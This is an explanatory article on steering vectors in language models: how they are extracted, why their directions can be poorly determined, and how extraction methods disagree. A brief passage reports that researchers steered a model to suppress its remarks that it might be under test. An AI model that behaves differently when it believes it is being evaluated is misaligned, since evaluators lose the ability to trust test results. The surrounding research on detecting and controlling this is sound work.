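# Steering language models along concept directions that are poorly determined

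## What is a steering vector, and when is its direction poorly determined?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while the model generates text. It is meant to strengthen or weaken one property of the text, such as honesty, formality or flattery, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Researchers usually obtain the vector by comparing the model's internal state on texts that have the property with its state on texts that lack it. This comparison produces a single direction, but that direction is often poorly determined, meaning that several directions fit the same data about equally well and another sample or extraction method produces a different one. How much this matters depends on why the data don't single out one direction.

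### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how the model processes them. The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A stack of layers then revises that vector using other tokens in the text, so the vector for "bank" differs between a passage about rivers and one about loans. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

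An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for a token at a particular layer. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 32-layer Meta model used in much of the steering literature, each activation has 4,096 numbers. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, an activation is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and the difference between two activations is an arrow with a length and a direction.

Each layer computes an update and adds it to the activation it receives, so the activation is a running total. Researchers call this total the residual stream and usually cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for the term. A steering vector is added to the total just as a layer's own update is, and every later layer computes from the sum. This makes steering easy to carry out, but it is not evidence that a concept lies along a single direction.

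### From contrastive pairs to steered text

The whole intervention fits in one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the concept. The same α can produce a much stronger push in one paper than in another because papers use different scales. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescales v to length 1 and sets the strength as a multiple of the length of each token's activation, while other papers leave v at the length computed from the data.

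The simplest way to get v uses two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the difference to the model's activations as it continued other text. The unsteered model completed "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model continued it with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

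A vector from one pair contains everything that separates those two prompts, accidents included. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of contrastive pairs, that is, pairs of texts that differ in the target concept:

v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

The plus sign marks the text that shows the concept, the minus sign marks its partner, and n is the number of pairs. The formula equals the average activation on the texts that show the concept minus the average on their partners, which is why it is called the difference of means. Suppose activations had only two coordinates and two pairs gave the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). The mean is (2, 0), because averaging keeps the first coordinate, which the differences share, and cancels the second, which varies between them.

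Their vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, illustrates the procedure. For each pair, the researchers wrote out a multiple-choice question twice, ending one copy with the letter of the sycophantic answer and the other with the letter of the alternative, so that the two texts differed in a single token. They ran both copies through the model, recorded the activation at that letter, subtracted one activation from the other, and averaged the differences over the dataset. Then they gave Llama 2 7B an open-ended question from a user who thinks people should eat only dessert at every meal, and added the vector at layer 13 to every token after the prompt. The model's reply called the plan a great idea when the vector's strength was 2, but declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat when it was −2.

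The dessert answers illustrate the method but are weak evidence that it is reliable. On multiple-choice questions in the larger 13B model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the matching answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability slightly, to 0.60, when it should have raised it.

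*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for difference of means. If the same vector is added to every negative activation, the mean difference brings the results closest to their positive partners, as measured by mean squared distance. For any vector v, this distance equals the scatter of the pair differences around their own mean plus the squared distance from v to that mean. Only the second term depends on v, and it is zero when v is the mean difference. The guarantee applies only to the average over the given pairs. Some individual pairs may still fit badly, and the theorem does not show that the pairs differ only in the intended concept.

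*AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that positive and negative texts often also differ in length, syntax or answer format. The mean difference includes all of these differences. A feature that varies along with the target concept in this way is a confound. Even the one-token pairs above can have one. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by whether the letter was A or B, so a dataset whose sycophantic answer was usually A would yield a vector that partly represents the letter A.

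Other extraction methods take a principal component (a direction along which the activations vary most) or train a probe (a classifier that detects the concept from the activations). Difference of means is still a common default, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses it because it is simpler and well supported.

### Why researchers steer

One reason to use a steering vector is that it can control a model without retraining. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector for Llama 2 7B in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, whereas finetuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. The time saved is modest at that scale. The adjustable strength, α, is probably more useful, because an operator can turn the effect up, down or off while using the model, but large strengths degraded the text, which limits the usable range.

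The other reason is to test what a model represents. A direction may correlate with a concept without playing any part in the model's computation. If adding the direction changes the output in the expected way, that is evidence of a causal role. In the best-known demonstration, researchers amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's responses turned to the bridge. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reported internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Gemotions*, a replication on Google's open-weight Gemma4-31B, states that the original study covered 171 of these representations and describes their steering effects as causal.

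Steering is also used in safety testing. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers steered it along directions derived from contrastive pairs and other sources to make it say less often that it might be in a test. This check works only if the vector suppresses awareness of the test without changing other relevant behaviour.

These uses have different requirements. An operator who wants politer answers needs a vector that produces them without harming the model's other behavior. A researcher who claims that a vector is the model's representation of politeness also needs to have identified the right vector.

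### The assumption of one direction

Both uses rest on the idea that a concept corresponds to one direction in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the simplest version, in which each concept has its own vector and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. Adding more of a concept's vector should then give more of that concept.

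The idea that networks represent features of their input as directions became prominent through 2013 work on word vectors, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). In that work, the arrow from "queen" to "king" was nearly parallel to the arrow from "woman" to "man". A widely used set of word vectors scored 75% on one test of such analogies but under 30% on a larger one, so the evidence was less consistent than its fame suggests. The modern wording, "as directions in activation space", dates from 2022. The survey counts two new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" that year and 447 in 2025.

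The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, in which all features are directions, and a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false for the models examined so far. For example, language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which requires two dimensions. The weak form is well supported, but it doesn't establish whether any particular concept, such as honesty, is represented as a direction.

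People who steer models often make a second assumption, that the steering vector is unique. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that calling a vector the representation of a concept presupposes that no other direction would have passed the same tests. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, describe two usual tests. Adding the direction should produce the behaviour, and directional ablation, which removes the part of each activation along the direction, should suppress it. Two quite different directions can pass both tests, so passing them does not establish that a direction is unique.

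### Measuring how far two directions agree

Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching coordinates. Dividing by both lengths makes the result depend only on direction. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the two-coordinate example above, the pair difference (2, 1) and the mean (2, 0) have a cosine of about 0.89.

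In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, because the products in the numerator of their cosine are about as often negative as positive and nearly cancel. In two dimensions, random directions often have a large cosine. The typical size of a chance cosine is 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2-7B-Chat, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 is about 19 times larger, far beyond what chance would produce.

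Two estimates of a steering vector with a cosine similarity of 0.3 are far from agreement, since the angle between them is about 73 degrees. They share a real component, but it accounts for only 9% of each vector's squared length.

The chance level of 1/64 assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space. If real activations varied mainly along 50 dimensions, two random directions within those 50 dimensions would typically have a cosine near 0.14, and a cosine of 0.3 would be less remarkable. A cosine near zero proves little, either about the concepts or about how the model separates them. Some researchers took perpendicular concept vectors as a sign that a model keeps the concepts separate, but Lee and colleagues recount that this evidence weakened once others observed that random concepts are nearly perpendicular too.

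### Three ways a direction can be poorly determined

The simplest cause is a sample too small or too noisy to determine the direction. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun computed vectors from random subsets of a set of 500 contrastive pairs. Most behaviours needed about 100 pairs before the cosine between the subset's vector and the full 500-pair vector passed 0.9. Agreement with a fresh sample would be somewhat lower, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs. In this situation there is one direction to find, and the estimate's error varies from sample to sample and shrinks with more pairs.

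More pairs do not help when the concept occupies several dimensions of similar weight. If the days of the week lie on a circle, the arrow from Monday to Thursday and the arrow from Tuesday to Friday point in different directions, and neither is a better choice for the direction of "day". The data can determine the plane precisely while the direction within it still depends on sampling noise, because the eigengap, the difference in variance between neighbouring principal components, is close to zero. In a behavioural example, Wang and colleagues tried to control a model's refusal of harmless requests under an instruction to refuse everything, and found that even five dimensions did not do so reliably. Steering along one direction in such a case changes one facet of the concept and leaves the others unchanged. A second estimate with a low cosine similarity to the first may be just as valid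 and steer a different facet.

Finally, many directions may produce the same behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared a difference-of-means vector with a principal component for five traits in two models. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the steered outputs scored about the same on classifiers for each trait. One explanation is a large null space, meaning directions in which a small change to the activations leaves the output unchanged. A steering vector can contain any amount of such a direction without a noticeable effect. Another explanation is that both vectors barely change the trait, which could also produce similar scores. If the equivalence is real, an operator can use either vector, but it is hard to justify claiming that one of them is the model's representation of the trait. The equivalence is also limited to the effects that were measured, so two vectors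 that make text equally formal may still differ in how they affect its accuracy.

One behaviour can show more than one of these patterns. Wang and colleagues found that a single direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests, and that several distinct directions worked comparably well. But in the same models, refusal under a blanket instruction involved more than five dimensions.

A confound is a separate problem, because it can leave the direction well determined but wrong. If every honest text in the sample is also longer, the direction will mix honesty with length, and a thousand more pairs of the same kind will only make the estimate of that mixture more precise.

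When two estimates of the steering vector for a concept disagree, one may have a component that the other lacks. That component may be another facet of the concept, in which case removing it would lose part of the concept. It may have no effect on the output, in which case removing it would change nothing. Or it may carry something unwanted, such as length or topic, in which case removing it would improve the vector. The cosine between the two estimates can be the same in all three cases.

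## Why can the data fail to fix a single direction?

Two estimates of a steering vector can disagree because of how the activations vary or because there are too few examples. Some methods use the direction in which activations vary most, but several directions may have nearly the same variance. Other methods train a classifier, and in a space of thousands of dimensions, infinitely many classifiers can separate a small set of texts.

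### Eigenvectors and the eigengap

The covariance matrix, Σ, describes the spread of a set of points, such as the activation differences from contrastive pairs. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one coordinate, meaning its average squared distance from its mean. Each off-diagonal entry is the covariance of two coordinates, meaning the average product of their deviations from their means, which is positive when the two tend to rise together.

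The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ are perpendicular directions along which the points' coordinates are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. It is obvious when the points form a long, thin cloud, but when the cloud is shaped like a round plate, the variance is about the same in every direction across the plate, and a few extra points can change which direction has the most.

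A researcher only has a sample, so the matrix she computes, Σ̂, differs from the true Σ by some noise. The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 limits how far that noise can turn an eigenvector. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, put it in a form that is easy to apply:

sin θ ≤ 2 ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / gap

Here θ is the angle between the true eigenvector and the estimated one. The numerator contains the size of the noise, measured as the largest error in the variance along any direction. The denominator is the eigengap, the distance from the eigenvector's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue. The same error can therefore do more harm when the gap is narrow.

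The theorem also covers a block of neighbouring eigenvectors treated as one subspace. The formula then depends only on the gaps between the block's eigenvalues and those outside it, not on the gaps within the block. This is why the plane in the days-of-the-week example can be well determined even when the directions within it are not.

Suppose there are three dimensions, with true variances of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.01 along the three axes, and suppose sampling noise puts a covariance of 0.05 between the first two axes where the true value is zero. For two axes, the angle by which the leading eigenvector turns satisfies

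tan 2θ = 2 × error / gap

With an error of 0.05 and a gap of 0.05, tan 2θ is 2, so θ is about 32 degrees. The estimated direction is 0.85 times the first axis plus 0.53 times the second. If the second variance is 0.20 instead of 0.95, the gap is 0.80 and the same error turns the leading direction by 3.6 degrees.

Another sample might have an error of −0.05, which turns the direction 32 degrees the other way. The two samples would give vectors 63 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.45, even though all three variances are correct in each sample and only one covariance is off, by 0.05.

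This error doesn't move the plane of the first two axes, because it mixes two directions that both lie in that plane. Only noise that involves the third axis can tilt the plane. If all three covariances are wrong by 0.05, the plane tilts by about 4 degrees, while the leading direction is still about 32 degrees off. The gap that protects the plane is 0.94, nearly 19 times the gap that protects the leading direction.

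In the first case the theorem gives sin θ ≤ 2, which is uninformative because no sine exceeds 1. In the case with 0.20 it allows a turn of up to 7 degrees, about twice the actual one. The bound has to cover the worst possible noise, and Yu and colleagues give an example in which noise only slightly larger than half the gap turns a subspace perpendicular to the true one. In the three-axis example, errors of 0.03 can likewise lower the first variance to 0.97 and raise the second to 0.98, which swaps their order and turns the leading direction by 90 degrees.

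Typical noise is less damaging than the worst-case noise covered by the classical bound. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) proves a bound that works better at moderate gaps when the noise is unrelated to the matrix. So the estimate may still be good even when the classical bound gives no information.

Rajput (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?*, uses the ratio of noise to eigengap to decide whether to use an estimated direction, and notes that the bound is uninformative once the ratio reaches one half. His experiments didn't involve language models or steering. In one, he estimated the directions of nuisance variation in motion-sensor data and removed them before training a classifier to recognise activities. Removal gave worse results than leaving the data alone in all six comparisons. In a similar experiment on rotated pictures of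 clothing, where larger samples determined the directions well, removal helped in all six. Estimation error may not explain this difference, because Rajput also says that the nuisance and task directions overlapped in the sensor data, so removal might have done harm there even with perfect estimates.

More data reduce the noise, but a narrow gap makes this expensive. Saad-Falcon, Ancelin and Romberg (2026), in *Global Convergence of Adaptive Sensing for Principal Eigenvector Estimation*, give the rate at which the best possible estimator improves:

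sin² θ is proportional to λ₁λ₂d / (gap² × n)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues, d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of samples. Halving the gap means collecting about four times as many samples for the same accuracy. By this formula, the example with 0.95 needs about 1,200 times as many samples as the one with 0.20. The rate describes the hardest case, in which all the remaining eigenvalues may be as large as the second, so activations that vary mainly along a few dimensions should need fewer.

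If the two eigenvalues are exactly equal, no number of samples can identify a leading direction, because none exists. If they are nearly equal, a huge sample would identify one, but having 5% more variance than the next direction is a poor reason to call it the direction of the concept.

The accuracy of difference of means depends on the length of the mean difference relative to the scatter of the pair differences divided by √n, where n is the number of pairs. It doesn't depend on an eigengap, because the method doesn't rank directions by variance.

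### Fewer examples than dimensions

A linear probe gives each text a score, w · h + b, where h is the text's activation, and classifies the text as positive if the score is above zero. The weight vector w is the probe's direction. If a vector z is perpendicular to every training activation, then z · h is zero for all of them, so w + z gives exactly the same training scores as w. With 64 texts in 2,048 dimensions, the possible vectors z form a subspace of at least 1,984 dimensions, and the training texts provide no basis for choosing among them.

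Perfect separation of the training texts also means little here. Unless the activations are arranged in an unusual way, some direction would separate the 64 texts perfectly even if their labels had been assigned at random.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, is one way to get a single answer. Suppose a text with the concept has the activation (2, 1), a text without it has (−2, −1), and the scores must reach +1 and −1. The smallest weights by sum of squares are (0.4, 0.2), a direction 27 degrees from the first axis. The smallest weights by sum of absolute values are (0.5, 0), which lie along the first axis. Both directions separate the texts, and the choice between them depends only on the penalty.

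Without a penalty, the direction still depends on how the probe is trained. Once a logistic regression probe separates the texts, making its weights larger always lowers the training loss, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction can settle. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that under ordinary gradient descent the direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the one that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. The direction converges very slowly and keeps changing long after the training error reaches zero, so it also depends on when the researcher stops training.

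*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this result with linear regression, where gradient descent selects the smallest of the infinitely many sets of weights that fit the data perfectly. A wide margin can be a good reason to expect a direction to classify new texts accurately, but it is much weaker evidence that the model uses that direction to represent the concept.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, encountered this problem in ResNet50, an image-recognition network. They trained logistic regression probes for 148 kinds of object, each with 50 images containing the object and 50 without it, and every probe separated its training images perfectly. Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, produced significantly different solutions from ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

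The 64 texts in 2,048 dimensions come from *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026). Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six categories of moral content, such as care and fairness, on OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Each probe had 2,049 parameters and 32 contrastive pairs of training texts. All six reached 100% accuracy at some layer, although each was tested on only 16 held-out texts.

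To test how stable the directions were, he resampled the 32 pairs with replacement 200 times and retrained the probes each time. The average cosine between a retrained direction and the original was 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers. In the ten later layers it was almost always above 0.80, which he counts as stable. But a cosine of 0.80 is still an angle of 37 degrees and, as with Braun's subsets, directions trained on fresh pairs would probably agree less.

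The random numbers used in training also affected the directions. Reblitz-Richardson tracked the six directions across copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. In an earlier run without a fixed random seed, the average cosine among the directions clustered around two values, 0.28 and 0.38. Fixing the seed removed this pattern but left the accuracy curve unchanged, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

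Some differences in direction between probes have little effect on classification. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares two measures of how similar probes' directions are. In simulations on several artificial data distributions, ordinary cosine similarity explained between 1% and 55% of the variation in how well a probe performed on data unlike its training data. A version that gives more weight to directions in which the data vary more explained at least 96%. The activations used for the study's real truthfulness probes have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 200. Much of the apparent disagreement between those probes lay in directions where the activations hardly vary.

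That result is less reassuring for steering. If activations never vary along some direction, the probe's component in that direction doesn't affect its scores. But adding the probe's vector to an activation still moves the activation along that direction, possibly to a point the model never reaches on ordinary text.

Difference of means tends to be more stable under resampling than trained probes. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run in which it had to answer immediately. They then trained probes to predict which activations would produce the right answer, fitting each probe five times with a different fifth of the questions held out. The median cosine similarity between the two least similar versions was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen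 2.5 7B, compared with 0.99 in both models for difference of means.

These probes were trained on thousands of activations, but activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so there were far fewer independent examples. The probe weights also pointed in a very different direction from the difference of means, and this kind of difference can persist even with unlimited data.

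### What a wrong mix does

Let u be the intended direction and w a direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. An estimate that is off by an angle θ towards w is

v = cos θ · u + sin θ · w

Steering adds αv to the activation, which pushes it by α cos θ along u and α sin θ along w. The push along u is weaker than intended, so an operator will probably raise α until the behaviour is as strong as she wants. To get a full push of size s along u, she needs α = s / cos θ. The push along w is then

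(s / cos θ) × sin θ = s tan θ

| Angle between v and u | Cosine | Strength needed for a full push along u | Push along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6° | 0.998 | 1.002 | 0.06 |
| 32° | 0.85 | 1.18 | 0.62 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| 73° | 0.30 | 3.33 | 3.18 |

The last two columns are multiples of s. At 32 degrees, the angle in the three-axis example, the push along w is 62% as large as the intended push, even though a cosine of 0.85 looks like good agreement. The same arithmetic applies whether w entered the estimate through a narrow eigengap, too few examples or a confound. The effect of the extra push on the text depends on what w represents.

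The second component of a mixed direction can be another facet of the concept. Suppose u makes a model avoid false statements, w makes it admit uncertainty, and both count equally as honesty. At a fixed strength of 1, steering along u alone has an effect of 1, while steering along the mixture 0.85u + 0.53w has an effect of 0.85 + 0.53 = 1.38. The mixture is supposedly the wrong direction, but it is the better honesty vector, and removing w would make it worse. If sampling noise had flipped the sign of w, the effect would be 0.85 − 0.53 = 0.32, because the vector would make the model avoid falsehoods but admit uncertainty less often. Two equally good samples could therefore produce one vector that works well and another that hardly works.

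If w lies in the null space and the push is small, w has no effect of its own. The only loss is the weaker push along u, and an 18% increase in α makes up for it. A large inert component, however, shrinks everything else in the activation, because language models usually rescale an activation to a standard size before a layer uses it. An inert component half as long as the activation and perpendicular to it would shrink the rest by about 11%.

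If w carries a confound such as topic or text length, steering at full strength also pushes that confound by 0.62s. Changing α doesn't help, because the ratio of the two pushes is tan θ at every strength. The visible side effect may be larger or smaller than 62% of the intended effect, depending on how strongly the output responds to w. More pairs will reduce w if it came from sampling noise, but not if the positive texts really differ in topic from the negative ones. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests this second case by planting a topic in the data.

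An experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggests how much of a probe's direction can come from confounds. For each object, such as a horse, they trained a probe and collected images without the object that the probe wrongly classified as containing it. They then trained a second probe with only those mistakes as positive examples. On average, the second probes classified 74% of test images correctly, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between an object's two directions was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets.

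Some of that similarity comes from the design, because the second probe learned from images that the first had selected. The accuracy is harder to attribute to the design. It means that features that merely accompany an object often suffice to detect it. A steering vector from such a probe could push a model towards those features as well as the intended concept.

This arithmetic assumes that the model's response is roughly linear, so that doubling a push doubles its effect and the effects of two pushes add up. That is reasonable for small changes, but later layers can make the response nonlinear. For example, the sycophancy vector of Panickssery and colleagues moved Llama 2 13B's answers the same way whether they added or subtracted it, which couldn't happen if the response were linear. If the effect of u levels off at high strengths while the effect of w keeps growing, raising α makes the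 side effect worse than tan θ suggests.

### Comparing subspaces instead of single directions

When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, comparing their individual eigenvectors across two samples mostly measures noise. Some recent work on concept geometry therefore compares the subspaces that the eigenvectors span. Subspaces are usually compared by their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only lines perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace.

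Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied how word vectors represent category relations such as "a bird is an animal". They assumed that words close together in a category tree appear near each other more often in text, and worked out the eigenvectors that should result. For a small tree of organisms, the second eigenvector separates plants from animals. The third and fourth have the same eigenvalue, and together they separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

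Any rotation of these last two eigenvectors gives an equally valid pair, so a computer could return one that puts flowers and birds on one side and trees and fish on the other. Someone interpreting that eigenvector alone might invent a concept to explain it, when it is an arbitrary mixture of two ordinary distinctions, flowers from trees and birds from fish.

To avoid this, Nava and Wyart compared the first k predicted eigenvectors with the first k measured ones as whole subspaces:

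g(k) = (1/k) Σ cos² θᵢ

where θᵢ are the k principal angles. The score is 1 when the subspaces coincide. In the three-axis example with all three covariances wrong by 0.05, g(1) is 0.71 and g(2) is 0.998, so the leading direction looks unreliable and the plane looks almost perfect. The choice of k matters, because a cut between two nearly equal eigenvalues brings the instability back.

Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 word trees for each starting word. The predicted subspaces matched those in word2vec, an early word-vector method, much better than a chance baseline made by shuffling the words. The same was true for the vectors that Gemma 2B, a Google language model, uses to score each possible next token. This is evidence that the subspaces are real features of the word vectors, but Nava and Wyart didn't test whether steering along them changes a model's behaviour.

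*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) applies the same idea to behaviours, representing each as a subspace and measuring the overlap between two subspaces by the average squared cosine of their principal angles. It tests whether a subspace matters by intervening on examples that weren't used to estimate it, and it doesn't treat individual principal components as mechanisms in the model.

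*Fisher-IRG* (2026), which covers both language and vision models, reports subspace measures alongside cosines between individual vectors. When the subspaces agree but the individual vectors don't, this indicates a stable subspace with unstable axes. *Does LeWorldModel Preserve Local Action Geometry?* (2026) examines a model that predicts how an environment responds to actions, and summarises angles only when the eigengaps are at least 0.05 or 0.1 of the total variance. In the three-axis example, the leading direction has a gap of about 0.03 of the total and would fail both thresholds, while the plane has a gap of 0.48 and would pass both.

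Even when the data determine a plane well, an operator doesn't know which vector in it to add. She can choose one by its effect on the output, or use a method that acts on the whole subspace, such as conceptors, which are matrices that keep or dampen each direction to varying degrees.

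## Do different extraction methods find the same direction?

Different methods can return different directions even on the same sample, and more data won't always remove the difference, because the methods compute different things. A single method can also return different directions on different samples.

### What each method computes

Difference of means depends only on μ⁺ and μ⁻, the average activations on texts with and without the concept, so, as Braun notes, how the positive and negative texts are paired doesn't affect the result.

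The first principal component of the differences is the direction along which the pair differences, hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, vary most, so it depends on how the examples are paired. The first principal component of the activations is the direction along which the activations vary most, whether or not that variation is related to the concept. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a researcher needs labelled examples to decide which way along it corresponds to more of the concept.

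The weights of a linear probe form the direction that best separates the two groups of texts, as measured by the probe's training loss.

The remaining method runs gradient descent on the steering vector itself. The researcher freezes the model's weights, takes a prompt x and a target text y₁, y₂, … that shows the concept, and adjusts v to minimise

−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; h + v)

This method chooses v so that adding it to the activations makes the target text as likely as possible. It is the only one of the five methods that uses the model's output. The other four use only activations, so they would return the same vector even if the later layers didn't use it.

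Im and Li show that the methods can disagree even on ideal data. Suppose every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector v\*. Difference of means returns v\* exactly. PCA on the differences usually subtracts their mean first, which here leaves only zeros, so the principal component is undefined. Without that subtraction, the component would be v\* itself. "PCA on the differences" can therefore refer to two methods that behave very differently on the same data.

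The principal component of the activations follows whatever varies most from text to text, and in Im and Li's illustration it is nearly perpendicular to v\*. A probe does better at first. If training starts from zero weights with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the first step of gradient descent is proportional to the difference of means, but later steps can turn the probe away from that direction.

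### A worked case in two dimensions

Suppose the texts with a concept and the texts without it form two clouds of the same shape, and the difference between their means is (1, 1). Within each cloud the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25. If the clouds follow normal distributions, the best linear classifier is the linear discriminant, which divides each coordinate of the mean difference by its variance:

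w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻) = (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4)

Σ is the covariance matrix within each cloud. The difference of means is 45 degrees from the first axis and the linear discriminant is 86 degrees from it, so the two are 41 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.75). With enough data, a logistic regression probe converges to the linear discriminant.

The same numbers also fix both principal components, if the two clouds are equally large and the pairs are random.

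| Method | Angle from the first axis | Cosine with difference of means | Texts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component of the differences | 0° | 0.71 | 60% |
| Principal component of the activations | 4° | 0.75 | 61% |
| Difference of means | 45° | 1.00 | 69% |
| Linear probe | 86° | 0.75 | 85% |

The probe and the principal component of the activations are 83 degrees apart, although each has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the difference of means. These figures assume unlimited data, so none of the disagreement comes from noise.

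The probe is clearly the best classifier, but it isn't necessarily the best steering vector. The average activations of the positive and negative texts differ by (1, 1). Moving an activation along the probe's direction until the probe's score rises from the negative average to the positive average changes the activation by about (0.07, 1.06). The probe's vector therefore leaves out almost all of the change in the first coordinate, which doesn't help with classification because the two clouds overlap too much there.

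That omission is a loss if the first coordinate carries another facet of the concept, harmless if it carries nothing that affects the output, and an improvement if it carries a confound. The means and variances aren't enough to determine which of these is true.

An optimised vector has no fixed place in the table because its direction depends on how the later layers turn the two coordinates into words, which the activations alone don't determine.

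Something similar happens in large models. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compares mean-difference vectors with probe directions for six dimensions of metacognition, roughly a model's monitoring of its own situation. One signal dominated the mean differences for all six, and the paper interprets it as a sign that the prompt had changed. A steering vector made from these differences would mostly push on that shared signal, whichever dimension the researcher meant to steer. The probe directions, by contrast, were nearly perpendicular to one another. In Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the cosine between any two was at most 0.15 in absolute value.

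The paper takes this as evidence that probes detect structure that the means miss. That may be right, but poorly determined directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. In Meta's Llama-4-Scout, the probes were less accurate and their directions were still nearly perpendicular, so the angles are weak evidence of whether the probes found six real features.

### Disagreement that changes behaviour

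Im and Li also tested the vectors on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. They steered at the same layer with every method and chose each vector's strength using separate validation questions. On multiple-choice questions, difference of means gave the best result for all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour was 86% with difference of means, 79% with the probe and 64% with either principal component.

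The principal components performed poorly because of their direction. When Im and Li plotted the corrigibility activations along these vectors, the positive and negative texts did not separate. The probe's direction was similar to that of the difference of means, but its vector was much shorter. The largest multiplier they tried was 3, so some of the gap between 79% and 86% may be due to the vector's length.

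The ranking was less clear for free-form answers, for which Im and Li extracted the vectors from pairs of full responses. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it showed the behaviour, and they compared the ratings after adding each vector with those after subtracting it. Difference of means gave the largest gap on four behaviours, and the probe did on the other three. For corrigibility, the gap was 2.3 points with difference of means and 7.6 with the probe, which reverses the multiple-choice result.

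On questions where the model already preferred the matching answer, difference of means lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points for each of the seven behaviours, while the probe raised it by 1 to 12 points. The mean difference is the best single shift from negative activations to positive ones, so it may push an already positive activation too far. The probe's shorter vector would overshoot less. An operator who steers every answer, even those that need no correction, might therefore prefer the probe's vector despite its lower average score.

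*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, with 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. It uses each direction both to detect a concept in a text and to steer the model towards it. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings of the response for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. It is zero if any of these ratings is zero.

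| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Optimised vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
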